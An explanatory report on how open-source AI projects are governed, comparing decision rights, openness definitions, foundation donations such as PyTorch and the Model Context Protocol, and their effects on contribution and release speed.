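# Choosing a governance model for an open-source AI project: speed, safety, control and community contribution

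## What a governance model settles and what an AI project needs from it

Anyone may use, study, modify and share open-source software under the terms of its licence. Much of the software behind modern artificial intelligence (AI) is open source, and many developers now also publish trained AI models. A project's governance model is the set of rules that determine who decides its direction, who may contribute, what it publishes and on what terms. Some projects write these rules into a charter. Others rely on unwritten habits, which newcomers learn when a maintainer (someone with authority to review and accept changes) turns down a proposal.

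An AI organisation that open-sources a project ends up with a governance model whether it chooses one or not. That model affects how fast the project develops, how much outsiders contribute, how well people find its flaws and how far the organisation can prevent misuse.

### Four questions with separate answers

A project can be open in what it publishes and closed in how it decides. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes two widely used software libraries, one for training language models and one for testing them. Anyone may download, change and redistribute both. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers from 14 open language-model projects. The developer from EleutherAI said that the group valued outside input, but that "we are the decision makers". The group keeps control because thousands of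 people run the testing library in production, and a careless change would break their work.

Access rights are permission to use, study, modify and share what a project has published. Decision rights, which economists call control rights, are the power to set the project's direction, including what it merges, supports or drops. EleutherAI gives everyone the access rights and keeps the decision rights. A user who objects can fork the library, which means copying it and developing the copy independently, but cannot make EleutherAI change its own version.

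The right to contribute is also a separate matter. SQLite, a database engine, is free for anyone to copy and use for any purpose, but its developers accept patches only from people who have filed an affidavit placing their work in the public domain. They describe the project as open-source but not open-contribution.

### What an AI project consists of

A language-model project has more parts than a conventional software project, which is mostly source code. Linåker and colleagues sort the work into six domains: models, data, software, evaluation, computing power, and non-technical work such as documentation and community management.

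Developers first collect and filter training data, mostly text. Training code feeds that data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, gives the model general knowledge of language. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Evaluations test the result. All of this uses computing power. Training Teuken-7B, a fairly small model from a publicly funded German consortium, took 800,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 91 years on a single chip.

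Access rights are worth less for an AI model than for ordinary software. Programmers who fork software need only time to continue developing it. Someone who copies a model's weights can run and alter the model, but to train a successor from scratch they also need the data, the training code and the processors. An organisation can therefore publish all its code and weights and still be the only party able to produce the next version.

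The parts also differ in how easily outsiders can contribute. Linåker and colleagues found that models, data and computing power tend to stay with a small group, because the work needs scarce expertise or someone owns the resource. They found that evaluation and documentation are open to many more people. So one project may reasonably have several sets of rules. EleutherAI, for example, keeps central control of its two main libraries but lets volunteers organise their own research projects in its chat channels.

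### Open software, open weights and fully open models

A licence determines whether software is open source, but a model's openness depends on which parts the developer has published. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and data.

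OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight. Their Apache 2.0 licence allows modification, redistribution and commercial use, although OpenAI adds its own usage policy. Users get the weights and reference code for running them. OpenAI intends to accept bug fixes to that code but not new features, according to SourcePulse's *gpt-oss by openai*, a summary of the repository.

The best-known attempt to say what "open source" should mean for AI came in 2024 from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply three things:

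- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, with lists of where to obtain any data that is public or for sale.

The words "for any purpose" matter to an organisation worried about misuse. A licence that forbids particular uses, however dangerous, fails the definition.

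Most of the dispute has been about data, because the definition requires a description of the training data but not the data itself. FOSS Force (2025) put the missing data requirement first among the objections, alongside the view that the term "open source" should never apply to AI. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that a stricter rule would leave only a tiny niche of qualifying systems, and that developers who can't share their data can still pass on what others need to build with their own. Both sides have a point, since nobody can exactly reproduce a model without its data, and much of that data is not the developer's to give away.

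In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a non-binding vocabulary that describes four grades of openness in AI. The Open Source Initiative helped draft it. The vocabulary's definition of "Open Source AI" is slightly stricter than the Initiative's own, because it lets a developer withhold data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible.

| Label | Licence | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data |
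|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI (G7) | Restricts use | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| Open Weights AI (G7) | Open source | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Open source | Yes | Yes | Description is enough |
| Open Source AI (G7) | Open source | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless sharing is impossible; then a description |
| Open Source AI with Open Data (G7) | Open source | Yes | Yes | Yes, all of it |

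"Open-weight" in its ordinary, looser sense covers both of the G7's lower grades, Open Weights and Weights Available, and nearly all the prominent models fall into one of them. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), from the analyst firm RedMonk, applied the grades to 40 models that were not closed. It graded half as Open Weights, half as Weights Available and none as Open Source AI, partly because RedMonk left out OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia. Both come with data, code and weights, but RedMonk did not consider them competitive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Mozilla cites a counterexample, a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published all of it.

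The definition has not caught on as an industry label. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) states that it did not gain support, and the Open Source Initiative has reopened the discussion with the first of a series of meetings, announced in its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). The definition still works well as a checklist, because each item corresponds to something an outsider can or cannot do. A user who has only the weights inherits the developer's decisions about data and training and has little means of examining them. Those decisions affect many users because reuse is concentrated. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

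### Who runs open projects

Linåker and colleagues give the most useful account of how open language-model projects organise themselves. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, generally for 30 to 60 minutes each. They started with the 250 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, then added some community-driven projects they already knew, because such projects were missing. This sample can show which arrangements exist, but not how common each one is or which performs best. For most projects, the evidence is one insider's account. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, which ran one of the projects and coordinated another.

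They distinguish five organisational models: projects led by a single company, a single research institute or several organisations together, and grassroots projects sponsored by a non-profit or a company. An AI organisation might also copy two arrangements from open-source software, the single leader and the foundation.

In some projects a single leader, usually the founder, has the final say, often by custom rather than by written rule. Linus Torvalds has the final say over Linux, the core of many operating systems. Guido van Rossum had it over the Python programming language until 2018, after which an elected council of five took over.

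A single-company project publishes its work but leaves the decisions to one company's staff. Meta's Llama models and Hugging Face's SmolLM are examples, and outsiders had little part in either before release. Users can make requests, which the company may take up or ignore. The licence can extend the company's control. Under Llama's terms, models that others make by modifying its weights must include "Llama" in their names, and users above certain thresholds need a special licence.

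A foundation is a non-profit body that holds a project's shared assets, such as its trademark and funds, on behalf of several organisations. Member companies typically pay dues, and a technical committee leaves most daily decisions to maintainers. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Meta started, moved to a foundation in 2022. Under this model, no single firm owns the name, though one firm can still employ most of the maintainers.

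Research institutes run projects alone or in consortia. Ai2 and AI Singapore each control their own models but depend on donors and partners. AI Singapore also needs a contract for most outside contributions because a university hosts it. A consortium divides the work through its grant agreement. OpenGPT-X, the consortium that produced Teuken-7B, had ten German organisations. The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS led it, and the Technical University of Dresden was responsible for evaluation.

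In a sponsored volunteer project, many people do the work and a sponsor supplies staff, infrastructure or money. SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit, lets its community run data collection and educational projects while the founders make the critical decisions about training. The BigScience Workshop drew more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations to build the BLOOM model. Hugging Face coordinated the project, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. The type of sponsor can be hard to classify. Linåker and colleagues class Aya, a multilingual project from the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, as non-profit-sponsored in one place and company-sponsored in another.

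The five governance models differ less than their names suggest. In four of them, a small core group usually decides what happens to the AI model itself, and only the consortium formally divides that power. They differ more in who may work on everything around the AI model and in what the core group has to offer to attract contributors.

### Four things to weigh

People usually prefer one governance model to another because of speed, safety, control or contribution, but each of these terms is vague enough to support almost any conclusion until someone specifies what to look for.

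Speed covers both how long a decision or release takes and how quickly outsiders build on the work, and both can be measured. For example, an interviewee from BAAI, a Beijing research institute, told Linåker and colleagues that within three months of the institute publishing a post-training dataset, outside developers had used it on more than 130 models. The two measures can diverge, since a firm that decides quickly in private may publish little that others can build on.

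Safety means finding and fixing flaws, and avoiding harm. Projects can count flaws from dated reports and records of repairs, but avoided harm leaves no record. Any estimate of it depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so there is more reason to doubt it than a count of fixed bugs.

Control is the power to direct a project, restrict its use or withdraw it. The developer of a closed model can suspend an account or change the model overnight. It can also add safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, which are meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer that publishes weights has less control, but it can still limit who may apply for a licence, which binds people who ask permission first. An engineer at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, told Linåker and colleagues about being unable to apply for the Llama licence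 from mainland China.

Contribution is useful work by outsiders, such as a bug report that leads to a fix, a dataset, a translation, a test, or a model adapted to a language the developer ignored. Popularity is a poor measure of it. Meta's interviewee said that Llama and its derivatives had been downloaded 650 million times and that users had uploaded about 60,000 modified versions. Neither figure measures how many of those versions anyone else used.

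These aims conflict most at release. Publishing a system lets outsiders inspect it but removes the developer's power over how they use it. With software, the developer can at least issue a corrected version and urge people to install it, but nobody can recall published weights.

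## Who holds the power to decide, and how outside companies respond

A company that publishes software under an open licence lets everyone use the current version but makes no promise about future versions. This matters little to a firm that can keep running the old code. But a firm that has spent money fitting its own product to the software can lose that money if the publisher changes its plans, and a firm that foresees this risk may not invest.

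### How hold-up deters investment

Economists call this problem hold-up. Whoever controls a project may exploit or strand a partner that has already invested in it. For example, a chip maker that wants programmers to run a popular machine-learning library on its chips has to write code that translates the library's operations into instructions for the chip, and someone has to keep that code working in every later version. The code has no use outside the library. Once the chip maker has paid for it, the company that controls the library can drop the code, favour a rival's chip or ask for something in return for keeping it. A contract would do little to prevent this because the field changes too fast for anyone to list the possible disputes in advance, and contributors to open-source projects seldom sign such contracts anyway.

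Some invented numbers make the choice clearer. Supporting the library costs the chip maker 4. The support brings in 10 if it lasts and nothing if the library drops it. If *p* is the chance of losing support, the expected profit is

10 × (1 − *p*) − 4 = 6 − 10*p*

which is positive only when *p* is below 60%. Suppose that one company controls the library and the chip maker puts the risk at 70%. It expects to lose 1, so it stays out. Now the company hands its decision rights to a board on which several firms vote, and the chip maker lowers its estimate to 30%. It expects to gain 3, so it invests. The licence is the same in both cases, and so are the access rights.

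In general, a firm that spends *c* to gain *g* should invest when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*g*. A firm can therefore justify a cheap investment even when its distrust is high. If support cost only 1, the chip maker would go ahead at any risk below 90%.

Firms that only use the library have less to fear. Suppose an app developer also spends 4 to improve a feature its product needs. It gains 10 if it stays on good terms with the controlling company and 7 if they fall out, because it can still run the published code. It profits either way, so a change of governance should not affect its decision to make the improvement.

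Sharing decision rights can also discourage the original sponsor from investing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sponsor is considering a redesign that would cost it 6 and be worth 10 to its own products. If it decides alone, it can count on the project adopting the redesign. If a board would reject the redesign half the time, the sponsor expects to get back only 5, so it doesn't invest. The project has then gained an investment of 4 from the chip maker and lost one of 6 from the sponsor. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, the economists who developed the theory, concluded that control should go to the party whose investment adds most to the total value, which is sometimes the original owner.

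### What happened when PyTorch left Meta

In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) tested these ideas on PyTorch, which Meta released in 2017. In September 2022, Meta announced that it was handing PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. PyTorch was already open source, so only the decision rights changed.

The announcement surprised most outsiders, but Meta and the Linux Foundation had been talking privately for over two years and had approached a few other companies by spring 2022. Yue and Nagle therefore treat April to September 2022 as a transition and start the "after" period in October.

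The study covers every commit (a saved set of code changes) to PyTorch's public repositories from April 2020 to September 2023. The commits came from 4,138 people, whose employers the researchers worked out from email addresses and online profiles. Meta employed 1,402 of them, and other companies employed 569. The remaining 2,167 had university addresses or no known employer. The main measure is participation, the share of a group's contributors who made at least one commit in an average month.

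The change affected everyone who worked on PyTorch, so there was no untouched control group. Yue and Nagle used three imperfect substitutes: contributors without a known company, outside firms that don't make chips, and company contributors to TensorFlow, Google's rival library, whose governance stayed the same. The TensorFlow comparison matters because ChatGPT appeared soon after the handover, and the rush into AI that followed could have raised contributions to any such library.

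The table gives participation before and after the transition. The last column gives the change in percentage points relative to contributors without a known company, with its standard error in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is compatible with no change.

| Group | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | +3.1 (2.0) |
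| Chip makers | 9.9% | 20.2% | +9.4 (2.6) |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 10.7% | −2.1 (0.9) |
| Meta | 12.1% | 12.4% | −0.5 (0.3) |

Yue and Nagle report that outside companies' participation rose by about 25%, but they divide the increase by the later level. Measured from the earlier level, the increase is about 35%. The estimate for outside companies as a whole is so uncertain that there may have been no lasting change. Only the rise during the transition is statistically significant.

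The evidence on chip makers is much stronger. Their participation doubled, and the comparison with TensorFlow gives almost the same estimate, 9.8 points with a standard error of 2.9. Chip makers did not increase their work on TensorFlow relative to other firms, so the ChatGPT boom does not easily explain the rise. Outside firms' commits also tended to rise and fall with Meta's across different areas of the code, so chip makers were not simply picking up work that Meta had dropped. The small decline among other outside companies, mostly app developers and cloud providers, is no longer statistically significant when the model compares each contributor with their own earlier record. This is roughly what hold-up theory predicts, since these firms could use PyTorch whoever ran it.

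Unlike other chip makers, NVIDIA reduced its contributions. Until March 2021, PyTorch fully supported only NVIDIA's graphics processors, and the company had contributed heavily for years. Yue and Nagle speculate that NVIDIA already had enough informal influence to feel safe, and that joint control diluted that influence.

Having a seat on the new board doesn't explain the rise in participation either. Microsoft and Amazon joined the first board but did not contribute more, and participation rose more among chip makers without a seat than among those with one. Outside firms seem to have cared more about the end of Meta's sole control than about getting a vote themselves.

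Two details complicate this result. The Linux Foundation took technical control of only the main PyTorch repository, while the estimates cover dozens of related ones. When Yue and Nagle restrict the TensorFlow comparison to the main repository, the chip makers' gain shrinks to 6.3 points with a standard error of 3.5, and there is no clear effect on the number of commits. They call these results equivalent to the main ones, which overstates the similarity. If decision rights caused the increase, it should be at least as clear in the main repository, where those rights changed hands. They argue that outsiders reacted to the public news about PyTorch as a whole, which is possible but hard to check.

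Meta also gave up little control in daily practice. It runs its own systems from an internal copy of the code, and as late as July 2024 only Meta employees could merge changes into PyTorch. The foundation's board handles business matters and leaves technical work to the existing maintainers, but it can take up disputes about whether PyTorch should keep supporting a particular chip. Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that members had brought such concerns to the board. Chip makers therefore responded to a shared say over strategy, even though Meta kept control of merging.

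Meta's participation jumped to 15.8% during the transition and then dropped back. Its relative decline is half a point and not significant when measured from April 2020, but 1.4 points and clearly significant when measured from April 2021. Several experienced Meta maintainers also left the project just before the announcement. This doesn't prove that sharing control discouraged Meta. Meta planned the change, and may have given PyTorch away because it already meant to spend less on it. An abstract from Nagle (2024) describes a "significant decrease" at Meta, but the 2025 draft calls the decrease small.

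Even a small decrease matters when one company makes most of the commits. Meta made about 71% of PyTorch's commits, and the 72 outside firms at the centre of the study made 7.19%. If commits rise and fall in proportion to participation, a 25% increase in those firms' participation adds 1.8% to the project's total commits (0.25 × 7.19), and a 2.5% drop in Meta's commits would cancel that (1.8 ÷ 71). By a broader count, outside companies made 17.92% of all commits in the project's history, which raises the break-even point to 6.3%. The assumption of proportionality is crude, since a company can have more people taking part while each does less. Meta's participation was about 4% lower in the year after the transition than in the year before it, which falls between the two break-even points.

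That fits the small net effect Yue and Nagle report. Their draft describes a very small net increase in activity in one passage and no net increase in another. The Linux Foundation and GitHub, which hosts PyTorch's code, fund Nagle's laboratory, though the draft states that neither had a role in the analysis. The Linux Foundation would presumably have preferred a larger net gain, so the small net effect is the part of the result least likely to reflect its interests.

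### Opening access and giving up control

An older study seems to point the other way. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, Boudreau (2010) examined 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. When a system's owner gave independent hardware makers more access, they developed new devices up to five times faster. When the owner also gave up control of the operating system, the additional gain was roughly ten times smaller.

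Much of the disagreement comes from where the projects started. Hardware makers lacked access to a closed handheld system and could not build for it, whereas PyTorch had been open since its release, so Meta had no more access to grant. The studies also differ because Boudreau counted new products built around a platform, while Yue and Nagle counted work on the shared code. A firm may build on a platform it does not trust enough to improve. Yue and Nagle also point out that Boudreau treated giving up control as the same thing as giving up intellectual property, which changes access as well. An organisation that opens a closed project should therefore expect most of the early response to come from access. Decision rights matter more later, when it wants other firms to assign their own engineers to the project.

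IBM went through both stages with Eclipse, a tool for writing software. It built Eclipse alone and released it as open source in 2001, according to *Competing on a Common Platform*, a conference abstract about the project. It later moved Eclipse to an independent foundation. In *From proprietary to collective governance*, O'Mahony and Karp (2022) followed outside participants through four governance arrangements. Participation grew as IBM opened access but fell when it was unclear who was leading. After the project adopted a structured, collective way to make decisions, outsiders contributed more and began leading parts of it, according to a managers' summary of the paper.

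O'Mahony and Karp give a detailed history of one project, without the comparison groups of the PyTorch study. They put more weight on the fear that IBM would capture the value others created, while Yue and Nagle emphasise the fear of losing support. Both fears should ease when the owner steps back, so one case can't separate their effects.

The period of unclear leadership is the more useful finding for an organisation planning a handover. PyTorch may have avoided that problem because it kept its technical maintainers throughout. A company that withdraws before anyone else can make decisions leaves decision rights vacant rather than sharing them, and may lose contributors it would otherwise have gained.

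### Why companies donate AI projects to foundations

In *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2024) studied 43 donations of open-source AI software to the Linux Foundation and found that companies give up sole control largely to gain other benefits, such as outside contributors, lower development costs and influence over industry standards. Individual developers inside the company often push for the donation. The PyTorch figures suggest that companies may not always get the outside contributions they hope for.

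OpenAI's donation of Open Responses in October 2026 shows how a company can still benefit from giving up control of a project. Open Responses is a common format for the requests that software sends to AI models. OpenAI modelled it on its own interface (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). Developers can therefore move software between OpenAI's models and any other service that adopts the format. OpenAI no longer owns the format, but its products will already be compatible if the format becomes the industry standard.

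Meta's leaders have said that they invested in PyTorch partly to control its future. Yue and Nagle suggest that this control was most valuable while nobody knew how companies would make money from AI, and that outside investment became more valuable than control as that became clearer. Mike Milinkovich, who ran the Eclipse Foundation, argued in a 2015 talk that joint management makes a platform more trustworthy. Riehle adds in his notes, *Mike Milinkovich's talk at OSS 2015*, that the platform also stops setting any one company apart. A company would therefore do better to donate the infrastructure that it and its rivals all need than the product that wins it customers.

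When a company donates a project to a foundation, it gives up ownership of the name and sole control of the budget, on which member companies now vote, but it may keep most of its technical authority. The Linux Foundation's membership agreement for the PyTorch Foundation leaves technical oversight to a separate document for each project, so paying dues does not give a company the right to merge code. An outside firm that wants to know whether its investment is safe has to read the project's own rules as well as the foundation's.

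### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it and donated it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Block contributed goose and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement (2025). By October 2026 the fund held ten projects.

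The eight companies behind the launch are the foundation's Platinum members, and each has a guaranteed seat on its governing board. A representative of the Gold members, from Shopify, joined in January 2026. David Nalley of AWS chairs the board and its treasurer works at Google, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*. Nalley (2026), *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, describes the early arrangements. A separate Technical Committee, with one seat for each of the eight Platinum companies, sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation listed an Anthropic engineer as the committee's chair and a Microsoft engineer as co-chair.

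The Agentic AI Foundation's price list for December 2026 shows what each kind of membership buys. The dues below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies pay somewhat more.

| Membership | Dues | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, limited to eight companies and full | Guaranteed board seat and places on all standing committees |
| Gold | $200,000 | A nomination for one shared board seat, filled by election |
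| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | Nominations for committees, and a place in working groups |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members in February 2026 and 305 by 22 October, when it announced new members including the Gates Foundation, the Royal Bank of Canada and Ant Group (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). These numbers show that many organisations want to be associated with the project, but they are poor evidence of contribution, because a company can pay its dues without writing any code.

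The board controls budgets, investments, member recruitment and the approval of new projects. Each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, according to the announcement of the move (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and Anthropic said MCP's governance would not change.

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, the lead maintainers have final authority. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification. Both lead maintainers work at Anthropic. David Soria Parra held the post before the donation. In April 2026, Den Delimarsky joined him and Clare Liguori of AWS became a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Other core maintainers work at Microsoft and OpenAI.

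### Whether large members replace the old owner

The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a web-standards mailing list that "it looks like a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) quoted the remark in a reply titled *Agentic AI Foundation*. The complaint is that a foundation takes one company's influence and sells it to a few rich companies.

Eight companies, fewer than 3% of the Agentic AI Foundation's members, hold all the guaranteed board seats and every seat on the Technical Committee. In April 2026, the foundation's *Members* page offered Platinum members, the tier these companies belong to, influence over strategy, budgets and new projects. The foundation has closed that tier, so a ninth company can't buy the same position. A small firm that wants the foundation to adopt a competitor to one of the eight companies' tools has to persuade the committee those companies fill.

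Companies outside the eight can still take part. Hugging Face and Alibaba, neither a Platinum member, donated two of the four projects the foundation accepted in October 2026. Members at every level can join working groups, and even Silver members may now chair them. Nalley adds that anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings. Eight competing companies are also less likely than a single owner to strand a particular partner, unless that partner threatens them all.

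Companies can't buy a vote on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself, so the complaint is misdirected there. The protocol's rules reserve no seats for companies, and a maintainer's position belongs to the person, not the employer. The remaining imbalance favours Anthropic, whose employees hold both lead maintainer posts. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the rules, and each change needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project. Core maintainers from other companies can therefore block a change, but the lead maintainers can remove them.

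Money and technical authority overlap in practice. Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI hold Platinum seats and employ core maintainers, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI also sits on the foundation's board. But the announcement of Liguori's appointment attributes it to design work on MCP and experience with the products that use it. A large company can pay an engineer to do that work for years, whether or not it pays dues. This form of influence existed long before the foundation did, and abolishing membership fees would not remove it.

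Ordinary members seem to have gained less than the complaint assumes. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Soria Parra said that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance, although members now give the maintainers more direct feedback from business users. Two months later, Pineda wrote in *A Stronger Voice* (2026), on the foundation's own site, that the path from wanting to contribute to actually contributing had "stayed foggy" for members.

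MCP had also spread widely while Anthropic still controlled it. By the day of the donation, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and developers were downloading its software kits 97 million times a month. Hold-up theory can account for this if supporting a protocol takes much less investment than adapting a machine-learning library to a new chip, because a company that has risked little can tolerate a partner it does not fully trust. The case for a foundation is stronger where outsiders must make large investments that they can't use elsewhere.

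An organisation that wants a foundation without corporate seats can copy designs such as that of the Apache Software Foundation, whose members are individuals who elect its board. FOSS Force (2026) describes Apache as more of a grassroots body than the Linux Foundation. A project can also limit one employer's influence directly, as Python does by allowing at most two of the five people on its elected council to work for the same company. MCP has no such limit, and adopting one would reassure Anthropic's competitors more than adding another hundred members would.

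## How decision-making affects the speed of innovation

A project's own work can slow down while outsiders build on it faster. Until Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in December 2025, a new version of its specification came out about every four months, but the next version took eight. Over those eight months, monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits rose from 97 million to nearly 500 million, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

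An organisation that wants speed has to decide whether it wants the project itself to move quickly or outsiders to build quickly on what the project has published. How fast the project settles a proposal and ships the result depends mainly on who holds the decision rights. Outsiders' speed depends more on access rights, although they sometimes need a change that only the project can make.

### Where a proposed change spends its time

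Suppose a developer proposes changing a software library in a way that would break some existing programs. Someone with authority has to read the proposal, the decision-makers have to agree on it, and someone has to build and test the change. Users then need time to adapt.

A single leader can read and approve a proposal in an afternoon because nobody else has to agree. Delays come from the queue of proposals waiting for review. If the leader can review five proposals a week and six arrive, the backlog grows by one each week. After a year, 52 proposals are waiting, and a new one waits more than ten weeks for review.

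A group of maintainers can shorten the queue of proposals by dividing the project among themselves. Three maintainers who can each review five proposals a week can together handle six a week, unless all six concern the same part. A change that affects several parts still has to wait until their maintainers agree.

Agreement is slowest on a committee of several companies. Members may have to consult their product teams, and a company that has built something around the software's current behaviour has a reason to object. The committee may not shorten the queue of proposals either. If every member must review each proposal, the committee gets through no more than its slowest member would alone.

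Testing and adaptation take about as long under any of these arrangements. A ten-week trial lasts ten weeks whoever orders it.

### Committees at BigScience, two sets of rules at EleutherAI

The BigScience Workshop, which built the BLOOM model, combined committees with a single final decision-maker, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer. More than 1,000 volunteers joined working groups on subjects such as data and modelling. According to Linåker and colleagues, Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 people on the project full-time, and most of its employees took some part. Only Hugging Face dealt with the administrators of the French public supercomputer used to train the model.

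A developer from EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience "was done by committee", and called this a poor way to run a research project. The developer said that committees take a lot of time, and that a group trying to direct dozens of people ends up seeking compromise rather than agreement. If that is right, giving one executive the final say did not make BigScience quick, because so much discussion came before each decision.

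This is the impression of one person, whose organisation prefers to work differently, and Linåker and colleagues did not measure how long decisions took at either project. Some of the slowness also came from BigScience's aim of involving people from many countries and kinds of expertise. To recruit them, it sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations before opening the project to everyone. A small team could have trained a model with fewer meetings, but it would not have involved so many people. The committees may have slowed BLOOM while helping other projects move faster. Contributors later took BigScience's code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face used what it had learned to improve its own software libraries.

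EleutherAI uses different rules for different work. Its core team controls the two libraries that outsiders run in production, while volunteers start their own projects without waiting for approval. When the staff like an idea but have no time for it, they sometimes ask the person who suggested it to lead it as an official project.

The arrangement requires approval, which is slow, where a mistake would hurt other people. A failed volunteer experiment wastes some of the volunteers' time, so there is little reason to require approval for it.

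### How a change gets into the Model Context Protocol

MCP has a more formal procedure, and it publishes enough dates to show where some of the time goes. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced written proposals and three ranks of maintainer in July 2025, a little over four months before the donation. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, require a formal proposal for any new feature or incompatible change. Bug fixes and clarifications skip the procedure. A proposal normally goes through these steps:

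1. The author takes the idea to the working group for that part of the protocol, which must agree to sponsor it. Core maintainers close a proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days, although the author can revive it by finding one.
2. The author builds a working prototype. A design document without code is not enough.
3. The core maintainers discuss the proposal at a meeting held every two weeks. They accept it, reject it or return it with comments.
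4. The author writes the final text and completes a reference implementation. If the change affects how software behaves, someone also has to write a test that checks whether other software follows the new rule.
5. The sponsor checks all this and marks the proposal as final, ready for a coming version of the specification.

The meetings cause only modest delays. A proposal that becomes ready on a random day waits a week on average, and each return for revision adds at least two weeks. A shortage of reviewers slows proposals more. In March 2026, the roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) called the core maintainers' full review of every proposal "a bottleneck" that held up working groups with the expertise to judge proposals themselves. The lead maintainers planned to let trusted groups accept proposals in their own areas.

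Model Context Protocol's core maintainers have delegated only some decisions about proposals. Working groups now sort the proposals in their areas, and a group's leader can close one, subject to appeal, according to the project's August roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But only the core maintainers can accept a proposal, so they receive fewer bad proposals without the process getting shorter for good ones. The maintainers also review proposals in their priority areas first, so a useful idea outside those areas can wait a long time even if nobody objects to it.

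Proposals have taken very different amounts of time to ship. One of the largest changes in the July 2026 version made the protocol stateless, meaning each request carries everything a server needs to answer it. Previously, a server had to remember earlier exchanges with each client, which made it hard to spread the work over many machines. Model Context Protocol dates the proposal for the stateless change to 18 June 2025, 405 days before it shipped. A proposal to retire three old features, dated 14 April 2026, shipped in the same version after 105 days.

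Slow voting probably explains little of the longer wait. The maintainers published their overall plan for the stateless design only in December 2025, and carrying it out took six connected proposals. Retiring old features was easier because they keep working for at least a year.

### Did the protocol slow down after the donation?

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is dated 5 November 2024, according to the change log for the second version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 release was the fifth version, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The table shows the time between versions, including the next one, which is scheduled for March 2027 in the latest roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

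| Version | Days since the previous version | Change in governance during the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | – |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | None announced |
| 18 June 2025 | 84 | None announced |
| 25 November 2025 | 160 | Written rules and formal proposals, July 2025 |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 | Donation, 9 December 2025 |
| 30 March 2027 (planned) | 245 | Move to a six-month release schedule |

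The three gaps before the donation average 128 days, and the one completed gap since then is nearly twice as long. These dates can't support the conclusion that shared ownership slows a project down.

The gap between versions had already grown from 84 days to 160 while Anthropic still owned the protocol. The donation left the maintainers and their decision rules in place, so there was no new committee to slow them down. The protocol had also gained many more users, and the July 2026 version was the largest revision since its launch. Either could have lengthened the gap, and we can't separate their effects using a single gap.

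Most of the extra time went on testing. Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025) scheduled 14 days for developers to test the November 2025 version, but a later change to the announcement delayed the trial version by three days, leaving 11. For the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026) fixed the text on 21 May, leaving 68 days for testing. The gap between releases grew by 85 days, and the longer trial accounts for 57 of them. The time spent designing and agreeing the changes grew by 28 days, from 149 to 177.

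The gaps are also a poor measure of output. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning* explains that the version date changes only when the maintainers make an incompatible change, so they can add compatible improvements without changing the date. A longer gap may mean that the project is doing less or that it is breaking its users' software less often.

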